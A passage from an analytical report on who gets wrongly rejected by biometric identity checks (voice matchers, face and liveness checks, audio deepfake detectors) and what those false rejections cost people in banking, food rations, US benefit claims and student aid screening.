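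The mismatch between neutral enrolment and fearful speech explains only part of the increase for fear. When the enrolment was also fearful, the rate was still 19.1%, so about 11 of the 17 points appear without that mismatch, perhaps because fearful speech varies more from one sentence to the next. Unlike speech raised over noise, a frightened voice may therefore be harder to match as well as different from the speaker's neutral voice.

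The size of the effect is very uncertain. The average again includes the five general-purpose models, which no sensible bank would use as a voice check. In another of the benchmark's experiments, which added noise to the same collection of emotional speech, the seven models designed for speaker verification averaged an equal error rate of about 5%, compared with about 39% for the other five. The 25.6% therefore probably reflects the weak models more than the strong ones.

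*InterBias-SV* also lists unresolved problems with its data. The released software can substitute one model for another without recording the change, and not all the results came from that code. The release doesn't include the lists of recordings compared, so nobody can check whether the neutral and fearful tests used comparable speakers and sentences. The two tests also used different numbers of comparisons, and actors performing fear may not sound like frightened customers. Fear seems likely to lower genuine speakers' scores, but a bank can't use these results to estimate how many frightened customers it would reject.

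### Accent, nationality and language

An accent is usually the same at enrolment and on later calls, so it makes a voice unusual rather than changed. Most of the evidence comes from recordings of celebrities. In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, Toussaint Hutiri and Ding (2022) tested two publicly available matchers on VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube videos, and grouped the speakers by sex and nationality. In the matchers' training data, 61% of speakers were men and 29% were American, the largest national group.

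They applied one threshold to everybody, the one that gave the lowest overall value of

cost = 0.05 × false rejection rate + 0.95 × false acceptance rate

and then compared each group's cost with the overall cost. By this measure, all groups of women except Americans did worse than average on the larger matcher, while groups of men were mostly close to average or better.

In the formula, one percentage point of false acceptances counts as much as 19 points of false rejections, so a group can have a high cost mainly because impostors get through. Indian women are an extreme case, with a false rejection rate 1.3 times the average and a false acceptance rate 13 times the average. The matcher was somewhat worse at recognising them and much worse at telling them apart from one another.

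In the invented model, suppose the threshold is 3.09, where the average false acceptance rate is 0.1%. A group with 1.3 times the average false rejection rate and 13 times the average false acceptance rate would have genuine scores that average about 4.9 and impostor scores that average about 0.9. Raising the threshold to 3.72 would stop about 12 times as many additional impostors for this group as for typical customers, but cause only about 1.2 times as many additional false rejections. Tightening could therefore give this group more protection per added false rejection than it gives others, at least against ordinary impostors. But giving its members the same protection that typical customers have at 3.09 would take a threshold of nearly 4, which would reject about 18% of their genuine attempts.

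Nationality is a poor stand-in for accent. VoxCeleb's nationality labels come from the citizenship listed on Wikipedia, and people with the same citizenship can have very different accents or first languages. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding point out that India has seven languages with more than 50 million first-language speakers each. The labels also wouldn't distinguish a regional British accent, like the one Mr N blamed for his failed check, from any other accent among UK nationals. Some groups, including Italian, German and Irish women, were also too small to give reliable results.

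Evidence about language is thinner. In the VoxAging data, the best matcher's equal error rate with no time gap was 2.9% for English speakers and 10.5% for Mandarin speakers. This may be because matchers trained mainly on English speech pick up less of what distinguishes Mandarin speakers. But the Mandarin recordings came partly from a different website, so recording quality may account for some of the difference, and there were only 67 speakers. The ranking of matchers also changed with the language. Of the seven matchers, one called TDNN had the highest initial error rate in English and the lowest in Mandarin, so the best matcher for most of a bank's customers may not be the best for the rest.

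A bilingual customer may enrol in one language and call in another, so their voice is both unusual and different from the one enrolled. Baali and colleagues report that matchers become substantially worse in such cases. They say the same about compressed audio, but their figures show almost no effect from compression alone. ECAPA-TDNN, for instance, had an equal error rate of 6.13% on clean speech and 6.15% after compression with an old mobile phone standard. Their general claim about language may well be right, but it isn't strong enough evidence to put a number on the risk.

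All five matchers had higher equal error rates for the 13 Black women in the collection than for the 40 white women, and a test of this difference gave a p-value of about 0.001. But the test treats the matchers as the sample, so it shows only that they agree about these particular women, not that the difference would appear among others. With so few speakers, a handful who were difficult for every matcher could have produced it.

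### Why studies disagree about who is disadvantaged

*As Biased as You Measure* (Hutiri, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that used the same training and test data but reached opposite conclusions. One found that matchers did worse for women and for people from outside the United States. The other found that they did better for women, and better for British than for American speakers.

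The choice of test pairs can distort comparisons between nationalities. Hutiri and colleagues note that in the difficult VoxCeleb test set, which the 2022 study by Toussaint Hutiri and Ding also used, 8% to 17% of genuine pairs came from a single recording, depending on nationality. Such pairs are easy to match, so a nationality with more of them looks better than it should. With a corrected set of pairs, the same matcher's equal error rate rose from 2.4% to 3.7%.

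The measured differences between groups also depend on the choice of error measure, even when the speakers and the matcher stay the same. One alternative to the equal error rate is detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates like the one used by Toussaint Hutiri and Ding. On the corrected pairs, Indian men did better than average by equal error rate (12% lower) but worse by detection cost (57% higher). German women had an equal error rate 2.9 times the average but a detection cost only 1.7 times the average.

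Researchers who want a single score for fairness then have to decide how to combine the groups. Hutiri and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. One, the fairness discrepancy rate, uses differences:

difference score = 1 − [*a* × largest gap in false acceptance rate + (1 − *a*) × largest gap in false rejection rate]

Here *a* is the weight given to false acceptances, and a score of 1 means no gaps at all. The other, normalised reliability bias, uses ratios:

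ratio score = average over all groups of |ln(group's error rate ÷ average error rate)|

This time, 0 means no gaps, and a higher score means a less even system.

The difference and ratio scores give opposite results when applied to the two groups' false rejections in the invented model. As the threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.72, the difference score (with *a* set to 0) falls from 0.99 to 0.88, so the system appears to become less fair. Over the same range, the ratio score falls from 0.69 to 0.39, which makes the system appear fairer.

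Hutiri and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. As they tightened the threshold, the ratio score improved for false rejections but got worse for false acceptances. At a threshold with an average false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the difference score for false acceptances was about 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. The ratio score was about 0.65, because the false acceptance rate was 0.5% for Indian men and close to zero for American men. An attacker who could try a new voice every minute would probably need about 17 hours to get past a check with the average rate, but only three and a half hours to get into an Indian man's account.

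They recommend ratios because of such cases. Ratios make sense for false acceptances, where the rates are so small that subtracting them would hide a fivefold difference. (A bank that locks an account after a few failures would stop this attacker in either case.) The recommendation is less convincing for false rejections, because the ratio in the invented model would improve even as the second group's rejection rate rose from 1.5% to 22%.

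Ratios also become meaningless when the starting value is close to zero. *InterBias-SV* compares the gap between men's and women's equal error rates in quiet with the gap in noise. One model's gap in quiet was only 0.04 percentage points, so dividing its gaps in noise by that figure gave ratios from −158 to +194. The absolute gaps, which are easier to interpret, averaged 0.9 points in quiet and up to 4.9 points with other voices in the background, but some models had higher error rates for women and others for men.

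If researchers publish each group's size and its two error rates at the shared threshold, readers can calculate both differences and ratios. Each group's equal error rate isn't enough, because it combines the two kinds of error. In the invented model, a group whose genuine scores average 4.5 instead of 5 has an equal error rate of 1.2%. So does a group whose genuine scores average 5 but whose impostor scores average 0.5 instead of 0. At a threshold of 3.72, the check rejects genuine users 22% of the time in the first group and 10% in the second, but impostors get into the second group's accounts about six times as often.

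The results for oral cancer and nationality include false rejection rates at one shared threshold, so they are direct evidence of who gets turned away. The results for stable speech disorders, ageing, raised voices, fear, age groups and language rest on equal error rates. For ageing and raised voices, there is separate evidence that genuine scores fall, which makes more false rejections likely at a fixed threshold. For the teenage girls in Common Voice or the Mandarin speakers in VoxAging, a high equal error rate could mean that matchers reject them more often, confuse them with one another more often, or both.

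## Who face checks and deepfake detectors get wrong

A remote identity check, used when people open a bank account or claim a benefit from home, has several parts, whereas a voice check makes one comparison. The user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software compares the two faces and runs a liveness check on the selfie. Failing any one step can end the attempt, so a product can reject many people even if no single step rejects many.

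Suppose that each of the four steps rejects 3% of legitimate users and that failures are independent. Then

share of legitimate users rejected = 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%

A user who fails each step of a four-step check 10% of the time would fail the whole check 34% of the time if the failures were independent. In practice, failures probably occur together, because shaking hands can spoil the document photo, the selfie and the liveness check. The overall failure rate may therefore be lower than 34%, but the same people will fail again when they retry.

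### Where each step can fail

A blind user cannot see whether an identity card lies flat in the centre of the frame, and a user with a motor disability may be unable to line it up with the on-screen guide. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a newsletter article about online age checks, gives both examples but no data on how often these problems occur. Glare or dim light can make anyone's card unreadable. Even with a good photo, the software has to find and crop the portrait on the card. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, some systems in a recent US government test began to fail at this step, and for a couple of vendors the failures differed between demographic groups.

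The selfie brings the same problems with framing and light, and the software also has to find a face of roughly the shape it was designed to detect. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports a 2024 survey of people with facial differences, such as scars, birthmarks, paralysis or unusual bone structure. One respondent couldn't set up face unlock on a new phone because they kept getting prompts to tilt their head up, which they put down to their small, receding jaw. Another, who has permanent swelling around one eye, gets prompts to open their eyes in passport photo booths.

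Matching compares the selfie with a document photo that may be many years old. Surgery, burns or a progressive condition can change a face in that time, much as cancer treatment changed the voices of the Dutch patients. One survey respondent was glad to travel mostly on fairly new passports, because their face might have deteriorated too much by the time a passport was close to expiring.

Active liveness checks require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the image. Someone with a paralysed face may not be able to blink on command. According to the newsletter article, liveness checks also flag the motion blur from a tremor as a spoofing attempt. This is plausible, but the article cites no measurements.

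### Five commercial products on people's own phones

The best evidence on complete checks comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government login service Login.gov. Between August 2023 and April 2024, it recruited volunteers across the United States, who photographed their identity documents and themselves with their own phones. According to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, they did this on their own, not in a lab. Each person tried five commercial products in random order, without learning whether any had accepted the attempt.

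Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, analysed the results for the 3,991 people who finished the checks for all five products. They gave the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

| Product | False rejection rate | Margin for groups | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
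| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin (higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Fatima and colleagues count two of the products as equitable across all groups. Hedgehog also had no group outside its margin, but they single it out for poor overall performance. It rejected more than half of all legitimate users, and any differences between groups were too small for the test to detect.

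The margins show how far a single group's rate could plausibly stray by chance, not the uncertainty in each product's average. With close to 4,000 participants, chance would move Marmot's average of 10.5% by only about one percentage point either way. To calculate the margins, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples of the same size from the participants, so that some people appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. For each sample, they recorded the largest change in any group's rate from its original value. They then set the margin so that only 2.5% of these largest changes exceeded it.

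One margin covers all 13 groups (five by race or ethnicity, three by age, three by skin tone and two by gender), so a small group with a noisy rate widens the margin for all of them. A group outside the margin very probably has a different rejection rate, but a group inside it may have one too. Badger could reject one group 7% of the time and another 22% of the time without the test detecting a difference.

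For Dingo, the rejection rate for Black participants was above 21.3%, which means at least 55 more rejections per 1,000 attempts than the average. Many of these participants were presumably also among those with the darkest skin, so the two results are closer to one finding than two. Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger also rejected people with the darkest skin at rates near their upper limits. None of these three results is significant alone, but the pattern is less likely to be chance when it appears in four of the five products. However, all four products were tested on the same 576 people, using the same phones in the same rooms, so poor cameras or lighting may have contributed.

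No product had an age or gender group outside its margin. This is weak reassurance for elderly people, because the oldest group starts at 51 and so combines people who are still working with people in their eighties. The study didn't group people by disability.

The true rates may be higher, because Fatima and colleagues left out everyone who gave up partway through, who they acknowledge may have been less comfortable with the technology. But a real applicant could try again after a rejection, whereas the study's volunteers didn't know they had failed.

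The study also can't show how much of the rejection comes from strict thresholds. The researchers included known fraudulent attempts so that vendors couldn't score well by accepting everyone, but the paper doesn't report how many got through. Hedgehog may therefore have been very strict or just inaccurate. The paper also doesn't report which step caused each rejection, although GSA planned to investigate this and whether newer or more expensive phones did better.

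### Government tests of liveness checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested liveness checks separately. In an earlier round with 661 volunteers, it wanted systems to reject only 1% of real users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. One vendor, Facephi, says its system rejected less than 0.2% of real users and showed no significant bias between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Facephi touts exceptional results on RIVTD face liveness detection test*.

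In 2026, DHS published results from a newer round of tests, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which covered six active and twelve passive systems. The minimum standard was now to reject no more than 5% of real users. Eight of the twelve passive systems met it, but only one of those also met the standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The other seven therefore rejected few real users partly because their checks were too loose to stop enough attacks. If a bank bought one of these seven and tightened the threshold after attacks got through, the published rejection rate would no longer apply.

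One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users. Another, from the vendor Idemia, rejected 4.8% of real users and missed 3.3% of attacks. The passive system that met both standards, from Paravision, had lower error rates than Idemia's on both measures, rejecting fewer than 0.5% of real users and missing 1.7% of attacks. No change to Idemia's threshold could have lowered both of its error rates, so the choice of product can matter more than how strictly it is set.

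Paravision (2026) says that its system outperformed the best active one in both security and user experience. That depends on which active system counts as the best, since one of them stopped every attack. Active checks are more work for people, who have to follow instructions and move on cue. Idemia's active check took 23 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds of processing for Paravision's system.

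Even a liveness check that rejects 5% of real users can't account for all the rejections in the GSA study. Selfie matching also went fairly well in the rally, with 10 of 16 systems meeting every minimum standard, but checking whether the identity document was genuine went poorly. Many of the remaining rejections probably come from document checks, from failures adding up over several steps, and from the cameras and lighting in people's homes.

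### What people with facial differences report

Face Equality International received 60 usable responses to its survey, 54 complete and 6 partial, mostly from the UK and the US. It advertised the survey on social media and through its members and activists for a little over a month. People who had struggled with the technology were probably more likely to respond.

| How often it worked | Secure apps such as banking apps | Passport e-gates |
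|---|---|---|
| Never | 14% | 12% |
| Occasionally | 4% | 23% |
| Sometimes | 29% | 23% |
| Every time | 21% | 27% |

These percentages cover only respondents who had tried each technology. The banking app percentages are consistent with a group of 28 people, or possibly 56, so the 14% for whom the apps never worked may be four people. Even if the sample were random, four out of 28 would be compatible with a true rate from 4% to 33%. The survey also had no comparison group, and e-gates reject many people without facial differences.

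Negative experiences seemed to be more common among respondents whose condition affects how their face moves. Face Equality International suggests that liveness checks might be the reason, or that software might have trouble matching images of a face that moves differently. It stresses that the data are insufficient to tell. Even people who rated their facial difference as barely noticeable reported problems.

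Two respondents describe failures in more detail. One had a job offer that depended on a criminal record check, but couldn't upload their identification to apps such as Yoti or the Post Office's, which "didn't recognize my face as being real or authentic". The other tried to register with Lemonaid, an online medical service, but the software couldn't match them to the photo on their ID. They couldn't find a person to help, so they submitted a support ticket and gave up. The first sounds like a failed liveness or authenticity check and the second like a failed match, although the responses are anonymous and nobody has verified either account.

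A survey like this can't measure a rejection rate, but it can include people whom a benchmark leaves out. The GSA study excluded participants who abandoned it, whereas Face Equality International heard from someone who has "given up trying" to log in to a banking app with their face. That person can't use fingerprint recognition either, which a test of face checks alone would not record. Other respondents say that whether recognition works depends on how far a wound has healed, whether an episodic condition has flared up, or whether they are wearing make-up to cover a birthmark. A benchmark that uses photographs of each person from a single day would miss these changes.

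### Detectors that flag one sex more often

Deepfake detectors are the counterpart of liveness checks for cloned voices. In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) tested two detectors on ASVspoof5, a standard collection of real and fake speech. With the same threshold for everyone, the first detector flagged women's real speech as fake 7.8 percentage points more often than men's, and the second 5.4 points more often. Both detectors performed poorly, with equal error rates ranging from 21% to 28%, so a bank using them would wrongly flag many callers of both sexes.

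Giving men and women separate thresholds cut the gaps to 3.6 and 1.4 points. An operator could do this only if it knew or guessed each caller's sex. The detectors also remained worse at telling real speech from fake for women than for men.

An earlier study, *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It tested six detectors on volunteers' recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, and most flagged men's real speech as fake more often than women's. The largest gap was about 40 percentage points, for one detector on American speakers in their thirties.

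*What You Train Is What You Get* explains part of the conflict. The researchers trained 384 detectors on speech with varying proportions of men and women. For 31 of the 32 kinds of fake, the sex with less training speech had the higher error rate. Training on equal amounts nearly closed the gap for detectors that worked from a plain picture of the sound's frequencies, but left most of it for detectors built on WavLM, a model already trained on a large body of other speech. Fursule and colleagues also used balanced training data, and error rates were still higher for women. A bank therefore has to measure whether its own detector makes more errors for women or for men.

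Results by accent are equally unstable. The most accurate of the six detectors that Yadav and colleagues tested flagged South Asian women about 52 points more often than Canadian women, and South Asian men about 33 points more often than Australian men. It also flagged Australian women 40 points more often than Canadian women, but flagged Australian men less often than any other group of men. If accent were the only cause, the detector should have flagged Australian men often too. Differences in microphones, or a few volunteers who contributed many clips, may explain some of these gaps.

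Detectors that examine sound and video together seem to perform more evenly across groups. *BabelFake* (2026) measured how often a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real video. Most gaps by sex and ethnicity were below 4 points, and the largest was between white speakers (81.1%) and non-white speakers (74.7%). This measure averages over all thresholds, so the gaps could be larger at a strict one.

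### Real speech from ill and disabled people

Yadav and colleagues also ran their six detectors on 21,855 clips of real speech from podcasts by people who stutter. They had already set the thresholds using a standard test collection of fluent speech. Depending on the setting, the detectors flagged an average of 71% to 87% of the stuttering clips as synthetic.

| How the threshold was set on the standard collection | Podcast clips flagged by the most accurate detector |
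|---|---|
| Misses 8% of fakes | 25% |
| Misses 0.23% of fakes and flags 0.23% of real speech | 70% |
| Flags 8% of real speech | 97% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest raised the false alarm rate from under 0.23% to 8% on fluent speech, and from one in four to nearly all on the podcast clips. Someone who looked only at the standard collection would not see this.

Stuttering may well add to the problem, but these results can't show by how much. The podcasts differ from the standard collection in their microphones, editing and compression, and the researchers had no fluent podcast speech for comparison. Detectors often fail on unfamiliar recordings of ordinary speakers, and one of the six tested here also flagged virtually every Common Voice volunteer.

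*HCFD* (Akhtar, Girish and Singh, 2026) covers more conditions. Its fakes are recordings of people with dysarthria, Alzheimer's disease or depression that were passed through neural codecs, programs that compress speech and rebuild it. These fakes resemble heavily processed recordings more than a cloned voice saying new words, so they test only one ingredient of modern voice generators. A detector trained on a standard collection of codec-made fakes correctly classified only 37% of the English dysarthria clips, 34% of the Alzheimer's clips and 49% of the depression clips.

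These figures combine real and fake speech, so they don't show that the detector mistook most patients' real voices for fakes. Akhtar and colleagues made seven fakes for every real recording, one with each of seven codecs. If the test kept that ratio, fakes made up seven-eighths of the clips, and an accuracy of 37% means the detector caught only between 28% and 42% of the fakes. In that case, the low accuracy mainly reflects missed fakes, and we can't tell from it how often the detector flagged the patients' real voices.

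Nobody seems to have published how often a detector flags real speech as fake for people with dysarthria compared with healthy people recorded in the same way. Until someone does, Beth's bank could add a detector to its voice check without knowing how it would affect her calls.

### Less protection and more rejection

A detector can fail a group in two ways. It can flag the group's real speech, which turns genuine callers away, or it can miss fakes of their voices, which leaves them open to fraud. Take an invented detector whose scores rise the more synthetic a clip seems, with real speech averaging 0, fakes averaging 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. At a threshold of 2.33, it treats three groups as follows:

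| Group | Real speech flagged | Fakes caught | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speakers | 1% | 75% | 7% |
| Speakers whose fakes average 2 | 1% | 37% | 16% |
| Speakers whose real speech averages 1 | 9% | 75% | 16% |

The last two groups have the same equal error rate but opposite problems. For this reason, *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) adds five measures that compare errors between groups. The remedies also conflict. To catch 75% of fakes of the second group, the operator would have to tighten the threshold to 1.33, at which the detector would flag 9% of real speech from typical speakers and 37% from the third group.

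Older people may belong to the second group. For *SCDF* (2025), Staněk, Srna and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 speakers in the European Parliament with four programs and ran five detectors on the results. For four of the detectors, the equal error rate was clearly higher for speakers over 70 than for those under 40, rising for example from 6.0% to 10.0% and from 9.2% to 16.7%. For the fifth, it hardly differed. The researchers conclude that detectors are less likely to detect fake speech when it imitates an older speaker.

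The evidence that a difference exists is stronger than the evidence for how large it is. The collection has fifty speakers across five age groups, so there are few in each group, and all of them are practised public speakers. It contains 236,000 fakes but only 1,250 real recordings, which makes it much more useful for measuring missed fakes than false alarms on real speech.

Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Age Gap*, found a larger effect. Two detectors had equal error rates of 14.1% and 12.9% on English speakers aged 18 to 45, and 27.5% and 25.8% on speakers over 60. On Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85, the rates were about 30% and 28%. But the older English test group had only two people, the fakes were rebuilt recordings like those of Akhtar and colleagues, and equal error rates don't show which kind of error increased. When Phukan and colleagues trained one of the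 detectors on older speakers' voices, its rates fell to about 14% for both languages. This suggests that the higher error rates come more from the detectors' training data than from anything about old voices that makes fakes undetectable.

The evidence is mixed on whether detectors raise more false alarms on older people's real speech. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of their detectors flag teenagers and people in their sixties more often than others, but their figures for women are less consistent. At the equal-error threshold, two of the six detectors flagged women in their sixties less often than women in any other age group, while another flagged them the most, about 23 percentage points more often than women in their thirties.

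At least one recent detector shows almost no difference by age. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy for voices under 40 and 98.0% for voices of 40 and over, on 10,240 clips not used in training. The researchers count groups as equivalent if their accuracy differs by less than 2 points, a generous margin when the overall error rate is only 1.7%. Grouping everyone 40 and over together also reveals little about accuracy for people of 80. Still, the result suggests that detectors don't have to fail older speakers badly.

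If detectors miss more fakes of older customers, the same check gives those customers less protection, whether or not it turns them away. Some vendors leave missed attacks out of the discussion of bias. ID R&D's *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Facial Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) argues that nobody suffers discrimination when a system misses a spoof, because the attacker is not a genuine user, but the owner of the targeted account is. An operator that measures only wrongful rejections could loosen the threshold to help older customers without noticing that this exposes them to more fraud.

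A bank also can't count on staff to correct a detector's mistakes by listening to the call. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged whether recordings were real or fake. They correctly identified 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed. If bank staff do no better, a genuine caller whom a detector wrongly flags would have more than a one-in-three chance of also sounding fake to the person reviewing the call.

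## What a false rejection costs, and who pays

A false rejection may cost one person a minute and another a month's income, but each adds one to the count behind the false rejection rate. The burden on the people turned away depends on how often the check rejects them, whether it rejects the same people again and again, what they have to do without, and how hard the fallback is. For one person over a year, it comes to roughly

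burden = attempts × false rejection rate × (effort of using the fallback + harm per day without the service × days without it)

The consequences of a false rejection vary enormously. In Face Equality International's survey, one person with a facial difference was locked out of their bank account until the bank reset it, and getting face recognition switched off took a call to head office. Another couldn't make transfers because they couldn't complete the face scan their banking app required. At a passport e-gate the delay may last only minutes, but one respondent dreads it because the officer who steps in is likely to comment on their face. This respondent asks friends and family to go through after them, so that someone is still on their side of the gate if they need help.

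In *Failures in Face Recognition*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) relays similar accounts from WIRED of people who couldn't access public or financial services. He blames engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces, and calls for backup systems that are easy to use.

### When the same people fail every time

Suppose 1,000 people use a check once a month and it rejects 5% of first tries. The failures might be spread randomly among all the users, or the check might fail to recognise the same 50 people every month.

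| Over one year | Failures strike at random | 50 people always fail |
|---|---|---|
| First tries rejected | 600 | 600 |
| Monthly visits that still fail after a second try | 30 | 600 |
| Monthly visits that still fail after a third try | 1 or 2 | 600 |
| People who never fail a first try | about 540 | 950 |
| People who never get through | 0 | 50 |

A 5% false rejection rate doesn't show whether failures are random or the same people fail every time. Allowing a second try removes 95% of the burden if failures are random, but none of it if the same people always fail. The harm to each person probably also grows faster than the number of failures, since many people can cover one late benefit payment from savings or a loan from a relative, but few can cover twelve.

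An operator can get some idea of the mix from its own records. Let *F*₁ be the share of legitimate users who fail their first try and *F*₂ the share who fail the first two. If some people always fail and everyone else fails independently at one rate, then

rate for everyone else = (*F*₁ − *F*₂) ÷ (1 − *F*₁)

With *F*₁ at 5% and *F*₂ at 3%, about 3% of users always fail, and everyone else fails about 2.1% of the time. Real users will fall between these extremes. The bigger problem is that some people give up after one rejection. If the bank leaves them out of *F*₂, it will underestimate how many people its check permanently shuts out.

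### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how stricter identity checks affect the people who have to pass them comes from food rations in India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies biometric checks in the country's largest social protection programme, which sells subsidised grain through ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches the households entitled to it, a loss known as leakage. This is ordinary fraud that doesn't involve AI.

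The trial took place in the state of Jharkhand, in an area with more than 15 million beneficiaries. Sub-districts introduced the check in random order. Where it was in force, a household member had to prove their identity at the shop against Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system, usually with a fingerprint. Elsewhere, households collected rations under the old rules for the time being. Because the order was random, the check is the most likely explanation for any systematic difference between the two groups.

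On its own, the check did not reduce leakage, and it slightly raised the cost of collecting rations for the average household. Households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the programme received 10% less in benefits than they otherwise would have.

The lack of any effect on leakage makes sense if shopkeepers were mostly cheating real customers rather than inventing false ones. A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the shopkeeper handed over. Similarly, in the investment scams in the FBI's figures, the right person passes the check and still loses the money.

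The loss to unregistered households would be easy to miss in an average. If they made up a fifth of all households, a 10% loss for them would lower average benefits by only 2%, which might be too small to detect in a survey.

In the second stage, the government used the electronic transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Shops whose records showed leftover grain got smaller deliveries. Leakage then fell substantially, but so did the benefits households received. One plausible reason is that some shopkeepers had already sold the grain that the records showed as still in stock, and passed the shortage on to their customers.

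The evidence for the second stage is weaker, because it rests on changes that coincided with the reform rather than on a random comparison. Critics writing for the website Ideas for India complained that summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that leakage fell after the biometric check was introduced. Their complaint is reasonable, because the randomised part of the study found no such fall. But the later drop still matters, because it came when the government changed how it used the data from the check.

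During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. A loss could mean one missed month or be permanent, so the figure doesn't measure how heavy the burden was.

The trial is also better evidence about adding a check than about where to set its threshold. The households that lost 10% in the first stage were those that hadn't registered an ID. A more lenient fingerprint match wouldn't have helped them, because they had no registered fingerprint to match.

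### Phone claims and student aid in the United States

In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, began using software to check all benefit claims made by phone for signs of fraud. The software looks for unusual patterns in a person's account, and anyone it flags has to prove their identity in person (Social Security Administration, 2025). The agency expected to flag about 70,000 of the 4.5 million phone claims it receives each year, or 1.6% (Nawrocki, 2025, *Social Security Unveils New Anti-Fraud Controls*). It also held every new phone claim for three days while it ran the check.

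Government Executive (2025) reported the first results, from an internal document from May. The agency had flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims as potentially fraudulent. Only two had a high probability of being fraudulent, and neither was certain. The processing of retirement claims had slowed by 25%, and the document recorded a "degradation of public service".

If each of the 110,000 claims waited the full three days, claimants waited 330,000 days in all, or 165,000 days for each probable fraud. Many people apply for retirement benefits well before they need the money, so most of this waiting may have done little harm. For someone who had already stopped work, a three-day delay could matter more, and a trip to an office could matter even more.

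The count of two probable frauds doesn't show how many the check prevented, because some criminals may have stayed away and the software may have missed others. Still, the agency didn't think the three-day hold was worth keeping and dropped it, as Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) describes. A spokesperson told AARP, an organisation for older Americans, that the agency would refine its algorithm "to flag only the cases with the highest probability of fraud", which means loosening the threshold.

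Student aid differs because fraud is common there. Criminals use stolen identities to enrol as "ghost students" and collect federal grants and loans. Blake (2026) reports in *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* that 31.4% of applications to California's community colleges in 2024 were fraudulent. The FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million stolen. Some attackers use AI, and the U.S. Department of Education lists "AI bots pretending to be students" among the frauds it stopped in 2025.

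The share of flagged cases that are actually fraudulent depends heavily on the base rate of fraud. Suppose a check flags 90% of fraudulent applications and 2% of genuine ones. Of 1,000 applications with California's fraud rate, it would flag about 283 fraudulent ones and 14 from real students. Of 110,000 phone claims containing two frauds, it would probably flag both, along with about 2,200 real claimants.

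In April 2026, the department began screening student aid applications (FAFSA forms) as people fill them in. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out four levels of risk.

| Risk level | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Low | The application goes through |
| Moderate | The application goes through, with a warning to the college |
| High | The applicant must show an identity document and take a picture on camera, or the application goes into rejected status |
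| Highest | The application goes into rejected status, with no chance to confirm identity online |

The camera step works only on a phone or tablet, and applicants have to complete it in one sitting. A real student placed at the highest level receives a message that begins "We have detected fraudulent activity on your FAFSA form" and has to go to their college's financial aid office to clear it up.

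That fallback doesn't cover everyone. According to Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026), a college must help a flagged student who has enrolled or been offered a place, by video call if necessary, but has no obligation to help someone still waiting for an offer. The agency also puts a form into rejected status when the applicant can't finish the camera step, although it lets applications through with a note to the college when its own screening system breaks down.

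By June 2026, the new screening had prevented more than $100 million in fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement*. The department had also screened applications submitted before the launch and flagged about 300,000 for identity and other checks by colleges. It does not say how many of those came from real students. It suspects that "the vast majority" of the applications more recently rejected in real time are fraudulent, and expects only a small number of legitimate students to need their college's help.

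That may well be right, but if 5% of the 300,000 were genuine, 15,000 students would have had to prove who they were, and some of them would have received their money late or given up. If the department counts all the aid that rejected applicants would have received as fraud prevented, students who gave up make the screening look more successful, because the savings include the aid they never got.

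The sensible way to settle this would be to follow a random sample of flagged applicants, including those who never contacted a college, until the department knew which were real. Where fraud is as common as it is in California, strict screening probably prevents far more fraud per wrongly flagged person than the phone checks did, but the burden on each of those people is no lighter.

### Who gains, who loses, and who decides

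| | What a stricter check may save them | What it may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fraud losses it would have to cover | Staff time and lost customers |
| Insurer | Claims for losses it covers | Very little |
| Fraud victims | Stolen money, debts in their name, months of paperwork | Nothing, unless the check rejects them too |
| Rejected users | The same, if an attacker would have targeted them | Time, distress, and whatever the check withholds |
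| Carers | Helping a relative recover from fraud | Helping a relative through the fallback |
| Frontline staff | Work on fraud cases | Manual identity checks and angry callers |

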